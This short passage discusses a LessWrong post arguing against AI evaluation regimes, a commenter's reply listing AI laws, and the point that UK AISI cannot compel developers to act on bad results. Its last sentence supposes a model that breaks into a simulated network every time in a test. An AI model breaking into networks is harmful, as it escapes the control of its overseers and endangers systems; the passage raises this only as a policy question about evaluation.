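*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the whole approach. Judging by a commenter's reply, one objection is that evaluations rely on regulations that do not exist. The commenter pointed to the EU's AI Act and to laws in New York, Texas, California and South Korea, and added that evaluators had helped get such laws passed. The commenter is right about the laws, but the objection partly applies to an institute like UK AISI, which cannot make a developer do anything about a bad result. Before a regulator spends £1.5 million on a simulated network, it should know what it would do if a model broke into the network every time.
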